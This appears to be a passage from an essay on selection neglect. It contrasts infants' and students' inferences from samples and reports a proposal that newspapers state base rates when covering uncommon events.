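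Selection neglect is still harmful on the second reading. In everyday life people usually don't know the selection rule and the calculation is seldom easy, so they will often fall back on treating the sample as random. The second reading also doesn't explain why students who knew they were missing something were so confident.

Infants succeed where students fail, but the tasks are very different. The infants could see what was in the box and watch a person reach into it or shake it. The students saw only what a computer selected for display. People may be quicker to look for a purpose when a person picks up a ball than when a ball appears on a screen, though none of these experiments tests that directly. *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences* offers another explanation. Researchers let infants experience samples but often give adults written descriptions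 of probabilities, and both children and adults reason better from experience. This can't be the whole explanation, since the students in the urn experiment saw the balls for themselves, though not the ones the computer left out.

If the main problem is that selection rules are unknown or complicated, labelling a sample as unrepresentative will probably help little. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that newspapers reporting an uncommon event should also say how often such events happen, so that readers don't need to work out how the newspaper chose the story.
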